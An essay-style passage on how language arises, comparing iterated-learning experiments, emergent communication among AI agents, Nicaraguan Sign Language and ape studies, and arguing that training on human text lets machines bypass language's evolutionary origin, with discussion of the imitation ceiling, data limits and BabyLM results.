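Simon Kirby's theory is that languages adapt to their learners. He, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith tested it with people in an experiment published in 2008. They made up words for 27 pictures, which combined three shapes, three colours and three movements. The first words had no structure. Each participant studied 14 of the words and then had to name all 27 pictures. The answers became the language that the next participant studied, through a chain of ten people. This process, in which each learner's output is the next learner's input, is called iterated learning.

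The languages became easier to learn, but at first only because they lost words. In one chain, people came to use a single word for everything that moved horizontally. The researchers then ran new chains in which they removed duplicate words before passing the language on. This time the words developed separate parts for attributes such as colour and movement. None of the participants had tried to design such a system, and most didn't realize that some of the pictures were new to them.

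Structure survives because it lets learners work out words they haven't studied. A learner who has studied 14 of 27 unrelated words can only guess the other 13. But if each word has one part for shape, one for colour and one for movement, the whole language has only nine parts. The words for 14 randomly chosen pictures include all nine at least 99.8% of the time, so almost every learner can work out the other 13.

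Several of the restrictions in the agent experiments correspond to conditions in these human ones. Removing memory, as Kottur and colleagues did, works like the limits of human memory. Fushan Li and Michael Bowling periodically replaced the receiver with an untrained one, much as Kirby's chains bring in new people, and the codes became more structured. Removing duplicate words penalizes a language that can't tell things apart, as the reward does in a signalling game. In 2015, Kirby and colleagues concluded from simulations and further experiments with people that structure comes from the competing demands that a language be simple enough to learn and precise enough to use.

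Limiting the number of possible messages is a less reliable remedy. It helped in Kottur and colleagues' small world, but in Chaabouni and colleagues' larger ones, the agents needed, on average, almost six times as many possible messages as objects before they could learn to communicate at all. Gradient-based learning seems to need room for error, which a perfectly economical code doesn't leave.

Larger groups of agents haven't helped much either, although human languages with more speakers tend to be more regular. In *Emergent Communication at Scale* (2022), Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues trained populations of senders and receivers on large sets of photographs and found little or no consistent benefit from adding agents. They also used up to 1,024 candidate pictures per round, where most earlier work had used fewer than 20, and found that the harder task produced codes that worked better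 on new pictures. In *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (2022), Rita, Strub and colleagues suspected that simulated populations are too uniform. They found that larger populations did develop more structured codes when agents learned at different speeds.

In many of these games, each agent only sends or only receives, so a sender never has to understand its own language. Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, trained large populations of agents that both send and receive and have no access to one another's internals. They found that codes with stronger shared conventions were easier to learn, which fits Kirby's account. Their setting is also closer to human conversation than two networks with fixed roles.

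### How quickly people did it

The emergence of Nicaraguan Sign Language is the best benchmark for these experiments. Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with one another. *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages* describes a school in Managua that opened in 1974 with 25 deaf students. Admission became easier in 1979, a vocational school followed, and by 1983 the two schools had more than 400 students. *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)* gives a figure of 251 deaf students for 1983, apparently for the first school alone.

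The students arrived with their own homesign systems. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* notes that these systems were limited as shared languages because hearing relatives used the gestures only with the deaf person, never with each other. At the schools, the children had peers to sign with but no established sign language to copy. Researchers divide the signers into cohorts by when they joined the community, which makes the history resemble one of Kirby's chains.

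*From Seed to System* traces how a furrowed brow became a grammatical marker of questions such as *who* or *where*. The expression probably came from gestures that hearing Nicaraguans already made. The first cohort of signers used it more often than people who didn't sign, but it became the dominant marker only with the second cohort, which learned mainly from the first. The language also changed in ways that didn't come from a need to express anything new. According to *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language*, both cohorts switched easily between characters' points of view when telling stories, but the younger signers marked these switches less with separate signs and more with the use of space.

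The artificial agents needed far more practice than the children and achieved far less. The training schedule that Chaabouni and colleagues used in 2019 amounts to 1.28 billion rounds to name 1,000 things. A child who had a thousand exchanges a day for ten years would have 3.65 million. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the networks started with random weights, while the children had human brains, knew a great deal about the world and already wanted to tell each other things. Unlike the agents' symbols, the children's gestures could also resemble what they stood for, so a new partner had a chance of guessing the meaning.

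### Agents that already know a language

Since large language models appeared, researchers have also used them as players. In *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026), the players' weights stay fixed, and another model proposes new written instructions for them based on how well they scored. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) used a design much like Kirby's, with 27 pictures and meaningless words such as *watopo* and *sanasowi*. The 45 human participants studied the words, while the models got the list of words and meanings in their prompts. People and models could both communicate using the vocabularies, even with each other.

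Such models can also coin words of their own. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that models that process both images and text do this when messages have to be very short. In *GlossoGen* (2026), groups of agents with a limited budget for messages developed codes that weren't English, and agents that joined later could learn them.

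These codes are new, but they don't show whether agents can invent a language from scratch, because the models have already learned thousands of words, the habit of putting an adjective next to a noun, and the conventions of asking and answering from human text. When such a model puts the colour before the shape, it may be following English. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes research on emergent language as the study of agents that start with minimal language, and these models start with a great deal of it. Their training text may even include papers on Lewis games. The models are like L. L. Zamenhof, who created Esperanto after growing up with several languages. His success shows that a person who has a language can make another, but we learn little from it about how the first language arose.

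Some researchers still train agents without human text. *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) looked for the game settings that produce the most human-like codes, judged by how well an invented language prepares a model to learn human ones. Human language still has some influence, because the search uses it to choose which settings to keep. The search can find conditions under which a human-like code arises, but it can't measure how often those conditions would occur on their own.

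### Whether invention itself is improbable

No population of agents has invented anything close to a full human language from scratch. We would expect this if inventing one is intrinsically improbable, but also if the experiments left out something important.

These games are limited by their simple worlds. The objects are mostly photographs or short lists of attributes, and an agent can say that a square is blue without putting one sentence inside another. It would need a nested sentence to report that someone else wrongly thinks the square is blue, but these games don't reward such reports. The lack of nested sentences is therefore almost no evidence of how hard they are to invent.

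The networks are also small. *Emergent Communication at Scale* was a deliberate attempt to scale up, yet Chaabouni and colleagues note that most of its experiments finish within a day on a single graphics chip. Developers use thousands of such chips for weeks or months to pretrain a large language model. Size alone may not be enough, since larger populations of agents brought little benefit in that study, but we can't infer much about large networks from ones this small.

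A rough calculation shows that the failure is only weak evidence that inventing a language is intrinsically improbable. Suppose such small experiments would fail 99% of the time if it is improbable, and 90% of the time if it is easy under the right conditions. Someone who initially gave each view a 50% chance should then raise the first to about 52%. The 90% is a guess, but it would have to be much lower for the failure to matter.

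Agents with a shared reward regularly develop signals that work, which suggests that agreeing on names for things is not hard for cooperative learners. Their codes become more human-like when they have a reason to save effort or when new learners keep arriving, and both conditions held for our ancestors. Conventional words and simple combinations are therefore less likely to have been the hard step, provided our ancestors could already learn and were willing to inform one another. The experiments can't show how likely evolution was to produce that ability and willingness, because programmers built both into the agents.

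A more informative experiment would use large networks and agents that benefit from telling each other about past events and what others said about them. The agents' interests would partly conflict, and new agents would keep joining. If the agents still produced only lists of names after long training, that would be real evidence that inventing a language is hard. Engineers who want machines that talk have had little reason to run this experiment, because they can train on what people have already written.

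## Training on human text as a way round the step

Engineers can build talking machines without knowing how evolution produced talking animals, because the machines can learn from what those animals wrote. This is the idea behind the bypass argument, which has four premises and a conclusion:

1. If language was a hard step, the improbable event was the origin of the language capacity. Passing a language on to new learners happens all the time.
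2. Speakers have left a record of much of what the capacity lets them do.
3. A general learning program can acquire many of these abilities by training on the record.
4. A program that acquires them this way doesn't need the improbable event to happen again.
5. Therefore the improbability of that event is no reason to expect machines to find language hard.

The argument doesn't depend on whether language really was a hard step.

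Evolution sometimes gets round a difficult step in a similar way. The ancestors of plants got photosynthesis by taking in bacteria that already had it. Engineers can also replace what evolution produced with something else. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of energy, where much of natural selection's work may have gone into the chemistry that powers living cells, but a computer runs on electricity. Training on text is more like what the plants' ancestors did, because the model uses what speakers have already produced.

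The argument depends mostly on the premise that a program can acquire abilities from the written record. Children learn languages easily, but they start with a human brain, so their success doesn't show that a program could do the same. The evidence comes from language models, and their training explains how prediction can teach more than word order.

Suppose the training text includes the sentence "Anna had three apples, picked four more and now has seven." Each time the model predicts the next word, it gets a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct word. A model that has learned only that a number belongs after *now has* might give *seven* a probability of 5%, for a penalty of 3.0. A model that can add might give it 90%, for a penalty of 0.1. Training adjusts the weights to lower the penalty, so it favours learning to add, although nobody programmed addition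 in. A model can also lower the penalty by memorizing sentences, but memorizing can't explain how it writes grammatical sentences that nobody has written before.

*The Darwinian mind of the machine* (Marc van Oostendorp and Roberta D'Alessandro, 2026) argues that training a language model is a fast form of evolution rather than learning. If that were right, models might have repeated the step at high speed instead of going round it. But natural selection keeps useful random changes, while training calculates which way to change each weight. The paper also claims that models go through more "generations" than all of life on Earth. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) in batches of 3.2 million, which makes about 94,000 updates. Bacteria that divide once a day go through that many generations in less than 260 years.

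Their description of the environment is more useful. They point out that our ancestors had no language to adapt to, whereas a model has to succeed in a "world" that already consists of language. That difference makes it possible for a model to bypass the hard step.

### Why engineers always start past this step

Building a computer requires learning a great deal from other people, so any civilization that builds AI already has language and some way of keeping records. Its engineers don't have to wait for language to evolve.

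This holds whichever assumption about observers is correct. Suppose language evolves either on one in ten planets with animals or on one in 10^20. The self-indication assumption strongly favours the first possibility, while the self-sampling assumption leaves the question to other evidence. Either way, every planet with engineers has language. The two assumptions give different estimates of how many such planets exist, but that number doesn't affect what the engineers can do. The bypass argument therefore avoids the dispute that complicates Shulman and Bostrom's argument from problem difficulty.

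A civilization with language may still lack enough computer-readable text to train a language model. The Brown Corpus, an early digital collection of English from the 1960s, contained about a million words, and GPT-3 was trained on roughly 200,000 times as many. Computers existed for about half a century before people had put that much writing online.

### Engineers without a corpus

One way to see how much the text contributes is to imagine engineers who have today's computers but are not allowed to give them anything that people have written, said or labelled. The engineers can talk to each other, but they may not program in rules of grammar either, since those would come from their own language.

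Engineers could let agents invent a language, but in experiments so far such agents have produced signals for objects and a few simple combinations. Engineers could also simulate the evolution of nervous systems, but Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this would take between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25. Simulated evolution would need at least ten trillion times as much computing, and the computing used to train newer models is not nearly enough to close the gap. A third option is to copy a human brain in software, but this would also bypass the step, using the brain instead of the text.

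Without a corpus of human text, engineers would probably not have a machine that can talk today, even if language was an easy step in evolution. The harder the step was, the more Earths they would have to simulate to reproduce it, and the more work they save by training on human text.

The thought experiment also shows why we can't infer from language models' fluency that language was easy to evolve. A model would learn equally well from the same text whether language evolves on one planet in ten or one in 10^20.

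One company plans to work without a corpus. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, describes a London laboratory founded by David Silver, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial, error and reward. The laboratory aims to build a system with no pretraining and no imitation. Huang and Lin think such a system could rediscover language, but they are investors describing a hope, so this is not evidence that it will work. If the system did invent a language, it would still have to learn a human language before it could talk to us.

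### The imitation ceiling

Text may pass on people's results without the ability to go beyond them. On this view, models face an imitation ceiling, meaning that a program that learns to reproduce what people write can't become much better than people. Silver and Richard Sutton, a winner of the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, make this objection in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025). They accept that training on human data has given models very general abilities, but argue that new theorems and inventions are, by definition, not in the data. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes their claim that in mathematics, coding and science, knowledge from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit".

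Silver and Sutton use earlier periods to illustrate the problem. A model that learned to reason from people 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one that learned from people 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. Imitating those people more closely would not have revealed either model's mistakes.

Sutton made a more radical argument in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025). He said that a language model learns what a person would say, while an animal learns what will happen when it acts. The animal can compare its prediction with the result, but a model in conversation can't, he argued, because nothing defines the right thing to say. He therefore rejects even the modest view that text gives a model useful initial beliefs that experience could later correct. In his opinion, a belief can't be a good starting point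 unless there is a truth to check it against. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that he illustrates the contrast with a video of a baby examining its toys.

A model that imitates people can surpass them, because it learns from many people at once. Suppose 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 70% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The majority will be right more than 99.99% of the time, so a model that gives the most common answer will be right far more often than any one of them. Edwin Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect in chess in 2024. They trained a model only on games between players rated 1,000 or lower, and it played at about 1,500 when it chose the moves it predicted were most likely. But a model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not clearly surpass them. Combining people's answers also can't correct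 mistakes that everyone makes, like those in Silver and Sutton's example.

The main reply to the objection is that training doesn't have to stop at imitation. Patel argued in the interview that a pretrained model gets some answers right, and that reinforcement learning can build on these. As a rough calculation, suppose a solution to a problem is 100 tokens long and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10^470 possible strings. Even if 10^100 of them were correct, a program choosing tokens at random would need about 10^370 attempts to find one. Under a rule like REINFORCE, attempts that earn no reward leave the program unchanged, so it would never begin to improve. A pretrained model that succeeds once in ten attempts can start learning immediately.

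The Chinese company DeepSeek tested this approach with a model called R1-Zero in January 2025. It started with a pretrained model and rewarded correct final answers to mathematics and coding problems, which a program could check. DeepSeek didn't give the model any human solutions to imitate at this stage. The model's score on a difficult competition for American high-school students rose from about 16% to over 70%. The reward supplied the definition of a right answer that Sutton said was missing. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* traces the current "reasoning" models back to the same kind of learning.

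In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Later models have gone well beyond that. These results don't refute the objection on their own, because some people can solve Olympiad problems too.

AlphaEvolve, another system from Google DeepMind, provides a better test because it found something that no person had written down. It uses a language model to propose changes to a program and an automatic test to select the best versions. In 2025, it found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method, which dated from 1969. The improvement is small, but it would have been impossible if language models were strictly limited to imitating human text.

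Sutton responded to the mathematical results by telling Patel that mathematics is different, because working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of computation, whereas learning about the physical world requires observing it. His point limits what the mathematical results show. A computer can check a proof in seconds, but finding out whether a drug works takes years of trials in patients. Nobody has a reliable test for many other tasks, such as writing a good novel or giving wise advice. The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than either side makes, which is that models can go beyond their training text where their answers are easy to check, and can probably do so more slowly elsewhere.

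The computer scientist Yann LeCun objects that text leaves out most of what people learn about the world. He calculates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that about two million bytes of visual information reach the brain each second. The total is about 10^14 bytes, roughly as much as all the text used to train a large model. This figure overstates how much a child learns from sight, because what we see in one second is nearly the same as what we saw in the second before. People who are blind from birth also learn to speak and reason well without any of this information. But LeCun's objection is stronger for physical skills, for which there is no record comparable to text.

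### AlphaGo Zero and the human games

If models can go beyond what people have written, they might eventually learn without it. This has already happened in the board game Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It had first learned to predict moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong human players, then improved by playing against itself.

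In 2017, Silver and his colleagues at DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which was given only the rules and began by playing at random. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network on human games. That network was better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero was stronger within a day. It rediscovered many standard human sequences and abandoned some of them for new ones. In this case, the human records had been a temporary aid, and relying on them had limited how well the program played.

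Sutton argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods which rely on human knowledge do well at first and then lose to methods that rely on computing power. He told Patel that language models may be another example of this. Patel agreed that most future computation would go into learning from experience, but saw no reason why that learning couldn't start from a language model.

Go is much easier than language to learn from scratch because every game has a winner, even when both players move at random. A program therefore gets a useful reward from the first game, as agents do in the simplest signalling games. A random attempt to explain why someone missed a meeting would almost never succeed, so the program would get almost no reward to learn from.

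A more basic difference is that the rules of Go determine which moves are good, while only a community of speakers determines what its words mean. A program can therefore learn the game people play by playing only against itself, but agents that talk only to each other develop a private code, and more practice would not teach them that English speakers call a dog *dog*.

Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances, provides evidence for this. In 2021, Anton Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent from scratch on a two-player version, and it became better than people. They then trained one for the full seven-player game, where success depends on cooperation, but its strategy was incompatible with those of agents that had learned from human games. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that an agent's practice against itself may not be enough in such a game, because there are several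 stable ways to play. There are vastly more stable ways to use language than to play Diplomacy.

Mathematics and programming are closer to Go. In 2025, Andrew Zhao and colleagues described Absolute Zero, a system that invented its own programming problems and checked its answers by running the code, but it began with a pretrained language model. Experience may largely replace human examples in teaching a machine to prove theorems, but a machine has to learn from people to talk with them.

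### How much text there is

If models need human text, the amount available matters. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human text good enough for training, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected the largest training runs to use the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

The largest datasets of known size contained about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, one-twentieth of the estimated stock of human text, and were growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in about three and a half years. If the stock were 1,000 trillion, reaching it would take only about 16 months more, so the forecast date is much less uncertain than the estimate of the stock.

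Such forecasts can still be wrong. Villalobos and colleagues predicted in 2022 that high-quality text might run out by 2024. They later postponed the date because developers had found that carefully filtered web pages work well and that a model can usefully train on the same text several times.

The limit applies to published text, not to language itself. Recordings suggest that people speak around 13,000 words a day. At that rate, six billion people would speak 78 trillion words a day and match the whole estimated stock of text in about three days. Almost nobody records these words, and most would be private or repetitive. Most also cover things that other people have already said, so collecting them would add little to what a model knows about subjects such as chemistry.

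Running out of new text would not undo what models have already learned. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (Patel, 2025), Patel compares text to fossil fuels, arguing that a civilization can rely on a non-renewable fuel without reaching a dead end, as long as it uses the fuel to reach something better. The comparison suits the bypass argument, which needs only enough text to teach a model language. GPT-3 could already write fluent paragraphs after training on 300 billion tokens, a thousandth of the estimated stock of text. A shortage is a bigger problem for anyone who expects further progress to come mainly from more text.

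### Culture as the advantage that machines inherit

Human text contains much of what people have discovered, as well as language. Some writers think that accumulating such discoveries set humans apart. Quintin Pope (2023) uses this argument in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* to dispute the idea that an AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead of its training, as human abilities leapt ahead of natural selection.

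Pope argues that in other species, almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only genes carry information to the next generation. Humans pass on part of what they learn. He assumes a brain makes two updates per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the shared culture, that is still more than 100,000 updates for every generation of genetic change.

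The figure of one in 10,000 is a guess, and nobody knows how one update in a brain compares with one generation of natural selection. But the general claim is plausible, because people have gone from stone tools to spacecraft with little genetic change.

Pope concludes that AI developers have already taken advantage of this. They put most of their computing into one large model that learns from accumulated human knowledge, rather than training millions of models, erasing them and keeping only a slightly better design, as evolution does with animals. He also expects that a model will need new data to master a new field, just as scientists need experiments, so his account is compatible with the imitation ceiling.

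The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied in *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* that Pope has the history wrong. Many animals pass on information without genes, for example when young animals imitate their parents or beavers inherit a dam. If passing on more learning were that valuable, other species should have evolved to do much more of it. Kulveit thinks human culture was a new kind of search, in which ideas spread, changed and competed across many brains at once.

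Kulveit also distinguishes between passing on more information and passing it on in a better form. Connecting a modem to each end of an old telephone line greatly increases the information sent without changing the wire, because a voice call uses only a small part of the line's capacity. Symbolic language may have been a similar change. A commenter on the essay argued that without it, no animal method of passing on learning could transmit much general knowledge.

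The bypass argument doesn't depend much on which of them is right. A model that trains on text gets the accumulated knowledge and the symbolic code that carries it, but it doesn't automatically join the search that produced them. In Kulveit's example, you explain something new to GPT-4, and the explanation is lost when you open a new conversation. Some newer products save notes between conversations, but a model's weights usually stay the same until its developers train it again. Human culture, by contrast, grows because people keep learning from each other all their lives.

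The dates in the human record also suggest that a model trained on human text gets two different things from it, language and accumulated knowledge. People probably had the full language capacity by about 135,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. A model trained on recordings of everything people said 100,000 years ago might speak fluently and know a great deal about animals and plants, but it would know no algebra. Much of what impresses us about current models comes from what people did in the long period after language evolved.

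Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and colleagues took this idea further in a 2025 article in *Science*, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*. They argued that we should compare such models with writing, print, libraries and markets rather than with intelligent agents. Those technologies let people use information that others have gathered, and Farrell and colleagues saw models as a new way to access human culture.

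Earlier experiments by Gopnik and her colleagues illustrate the difference between passing on knowledge and inventing something. The researchers asked children, adults and several language models which object to use to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with drawing, and a teapot with a round base. The children usually chose the teapot, while the models did so less reliably. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones.

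Comparing models with libraries explains well why pretraining works, but less well what happens after it. R1-Zero got better at mathematics by practising, which a library doesn't do. Someone can accept that a model's knowledge of language is entirely inherited and still think the model can develop abilities of its own.

### Obstacles that text does not remove

The bypass argument removes one reason for thinking that AI is difficult. It doesn't show that the rest of intelligence is easy, because the success of language models is evidence mainly about abilities that people use when they write. The learner might also have needed some special built-in structure that is hard to design. How much of our understanding of one another a model can learn from text is a separate question.

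Sutton thinks that language is only "a small veneer" on an intelligence that humans share with other animals. He told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. If he is right, language may have been a very improbable step in evolution and still be a small part of what makes intelligence hard to build. Some models can prove theorems, which suggests that much of human thought does come with language, but nobody has shown that these models can do what a squirrel does.

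Text can also carry the products of any hard steps that came long before humans, such as the origin of nervous systems, because people use their whole minds when they write. But it carries those products only as far as they show up in words. Someone who describes crossing a stream on a fallen log will mention the log and the water, and perhaps being afraid, but not the hundreds of small movements that kept them from falling in.

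## What a learner needs in order to acquire language from examples

The bypass argument assumes that a program can learn a language from a record of it, but almost no animals can learn one from examples. Dogs and cats live among people who talk all day, and they don't learn to talk. Perhaps the improbable event was the origin of a brain that can learn language. If so, engineers with a vast record of language might still lack a program that could learn from it.

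### Apes raised among people

Apes seem the most likely animals to learn language from exposure, because their brains are most like ours. Around 1950, Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home. After years of coaching, she could say about four words. Apes control their hands much better than their voices, so later researchers taught them signs or symbols.

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Terrace began a project in which people raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and signed to him. In less than four years, Nim learned about 125 signs from American Sign Language. Terrace counted a sign as learned only after three observers had separately seen Nim use it unprompted and Nim had then used it on five days in a row. The teachers recorded more than 19,000 of Nim's combinations of signs. Some had a fairly regular order, with the sign for *more* usually first, and Terrace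 initially took this as evidence of grammar.

Terrace changed his mind after watching video recordings of Nim. Nim's utterances still averaged fewer than two signs, while children's sentences get longer every few months. His longest, at sixteen signs, was roughly *give orange me give eat orange me eat orange give me eat orange give me you*. About 40% of his utterances repeated some or all of what a teacher had just signed, and only about 12% came without a teacher signing first. Terrace and his colleagues concluded in 1979 that apes had not shown they could make sentences.

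Other ape researchers replied that the project, which went through about 60 teachers, had drilled Nim to respond on cue. In 1989, Chris O'Sullivan and Carey Yeager found that he signed spontaneously much more often in relaxed conversation. That weakens the criticism about prompting, but it doesn't show that he had grammar. In 2013, the linguist Charles Yang found that young children's two-word combinations were about as varied as a rule would generate. Nim's were less varied, as we would expect if he had memorized them.

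The bonobo Kanzi did better with less teaching. The psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh was trying to teach his adoptive mother to use a keyboard of symbols, and Kanzi, an infant playing nearby, learned the symbols on his own. He also heard a great deal of English. When he was eight, the researchers gave him 660 spoken requests, including odd ones such as pouring the lemonade into the Coke. The speaker often stayed out of sight to avoid giving him hints. Kanzi carried out 72% of the requests correctly, compared with 66% for a two-year-old girl.

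Many of these requests need little grammar, because someone who knows the words *ball* and *box* can usually guess what to do with them. In 2017, the linguist Robert Truswell looked separately at requests to do the same thing with two objects, such as showing someone the milk and the dog, where the listener has to treat *the milk and the dog* as a unit. Kanzi got 22% of these right and the girl got 68%, though there were fewer than 20 of them.

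The ape Kanzi learned to understand many spoken words from exposure alone, but exposure hasn't produced full language in any of the apes studied. The studies don't show what apes lack. It could be a capacity for nested structure, the motive to share information that Tomasello emphasizes, or simply a brain as large as ours.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky has long argued that children must have something built in, because they end up knowing more about their language than they could have learned from what they hear. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. The standard example is how English speakers form questions.

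A child hears sentences such as *The boy is happy* and *Is the boy happy?* One rule that fits them is to move the first *is* to the front. Another is to move the *is* of the main clause. The rules give different results only when another *is* comes before the main one, as in *The boy who is smiling is happy*. Moving the first *is* gives *Is the boy who smiling is happy?*, which is wrong. Moving the main one gives *Is the boy who is smiling happy?*

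The wrong rule looks simpler, since it requires only the order of the words, while the right one requires the nested structure of the sentence. In 1987, Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama prompted 30 children aged three to five to ask such questions. The children made various mistakes, but never the one the wrong rule would produce. Chomsky concludes that children never consider rules based on word order alone, because an inherited universal grammar limits the grammars they can consider. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro explain that, on this view, a language grows in a child much as an organ does, since an organ needs food but the particular food doesn't determine its form.

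How poor the stimulus is depends on what children hear. In 2002, Julie Legate and Charles Yang searched transcripts of speech to a girl called Nina and found only 14 questions that would distinguish the two rules, among about 46,500 sentences. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) puts the number of words a child hears by the age of five at about 50 million. At five words a sentence, that is 10 million sentences, which would include about 3,000 of these questions if Nina's case is typical.

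Nobody tells children which sentences are impossible, and this seems to make their task harder. In 1967, E. Mark Gold proved that for many families of languages, no method is certain to find the right one from correct sentences alone. A learner that estimates probabilities can avoid this problem by noticing what never occurs. Suppose a child is considering two grammars, a strict one that allows only the correct form of a question and a loose one under which speakers would use the correct and incorrect forms equally often. Ten correct questions in a row are 2^10, or 1,024, times as probable under the strict grammar.

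So the evidence about English questions may be enough, if the right rule is among those the child considers. The argument is stronger for rarer constructions. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro mention subtle contrasts between English and Italian noun phrases that almost never occur in collections of text, even though native speakers have clear intuitions about them.

### A general learner with far more words

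Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer, which contains no rules of grammar. It does have built-in tendencies, such as relating each word to all the earlier ones, and Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro compare these to a genome. But these tendencies are not specific to language, and engineers also use transformers to process images and predict the shapes of proteins.

Models with this design write text with very few grammatical errors. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro use a Dutch example of the poverty of the stimulus, in which speakers can shorten *dat is* ("that is") in some positions but not others. English has a similar restriction, since *that's good* is fine but *I know what that's* is not. When they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro about the Dutch sentences, it distinguished them correctly and explained the difference structurally. This was an informal test,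 and the model may have read linguists' discussions of such cases.

In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language* (2024), the psychologist Steven Piantadosi argues from these results that models learn grammar from examples without any innate principles, so the main reason for believing in such principles is gone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Three Things That LLMs Have Made Us Rethink*, recalls hiring meetings at MIT in the early 2000s at which Chomsky's followers claimed that statistical approaches to language would never produce anything useful. Brooks thinks they were wrong about that, but he is less sure that universal grammar is wrong, because models get much more text than children do.

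Large language models learn from far more words than children do. Bazin and colleagues report that developers typically train them on trillions of words. Even GPT-3's roughly 200 billion words were about 4,000 times as many as a five-year-old has heard. Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro calculate that a person would have to read continuously for about 2,855 years to finish GPT-3's training text. Piantadosi's conclusion would follow more directly if a model could learn grammar from about as many words as a child hears.

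### Training on a child's share of words

The BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, tests this. Teams train models on at most 10 million words in one track and 100 million in another, which Bazin and colleagues' estimate puts at roughly one year and ten years of listening for a child. The training text includes speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

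The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical respect, such as *The keys to the cabinet are missing* and *The keys to the cabinet is missing*. The model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

The table gives scores from several rounds. The figures for people and for GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, come from Bazin and colleagues. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) lists standings from July 2026, and *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives the best English score in the 100-million-word track as of May 2026.

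| Learner | Words of training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, a standard design, 2026 standings | 10 million | 65% |
| GPT-BERT, a version from the 2026 standings | 10 million | 72% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| Best English score, May 2026 | 100 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 winner | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | | about 90% |
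| Adults, combining their answers | | 96% |

The 2024 winner therefore came close to individual adults, but it had help that children don't get. Two-thirds of its training text came from outside the competition's own collection, and half of that was Cosmopedia, a set of textbooks and stories written by a large language model. It also learned by predicting missing words from the words on both sides, while a listener hears a sentence in order. GPT-2, which predicts only from earlier words, did considerably worse.

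The 2024 BabyLM Challenge also set no limit on how often a model could go through the text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a new rule that limits models to 100 million words in the smaller track and a billion in the larger one, counting repeats. A child, who hears each sentence once, would still need about a century to hear a billion words.

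Under this rule, progress has been slow. In 2025, the best entry in the 100-million-word track averaged 58.4 on a set of language tasks including BLiMP, while the best version of the previous year's winning design scored 63.0. In the smaller track, the winner beat that design by one point. Some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, trained on vastly more text. Either most of the grammar in BLiMP is learnable from 100 million words, or the test is too easy to measure what the extra text adds.

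The 2026 call for papers, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese and keeps the same two word limits for English. In the 10-million-word track, *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a model that scored 72% on BLiMP and ranked eighth of 127 entries. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) report a model that led the multilingual track when they submitted it, 11 points ahead of the baseline. They used a larger model, trained it on individual characters, and condensed the English text and translated it into Dutch and Chinese. These methods are useful to engineers, but children don't learn from the same text in three languages. The standings are provisional, since BabyLM will hold its 2026 workshop in late October.

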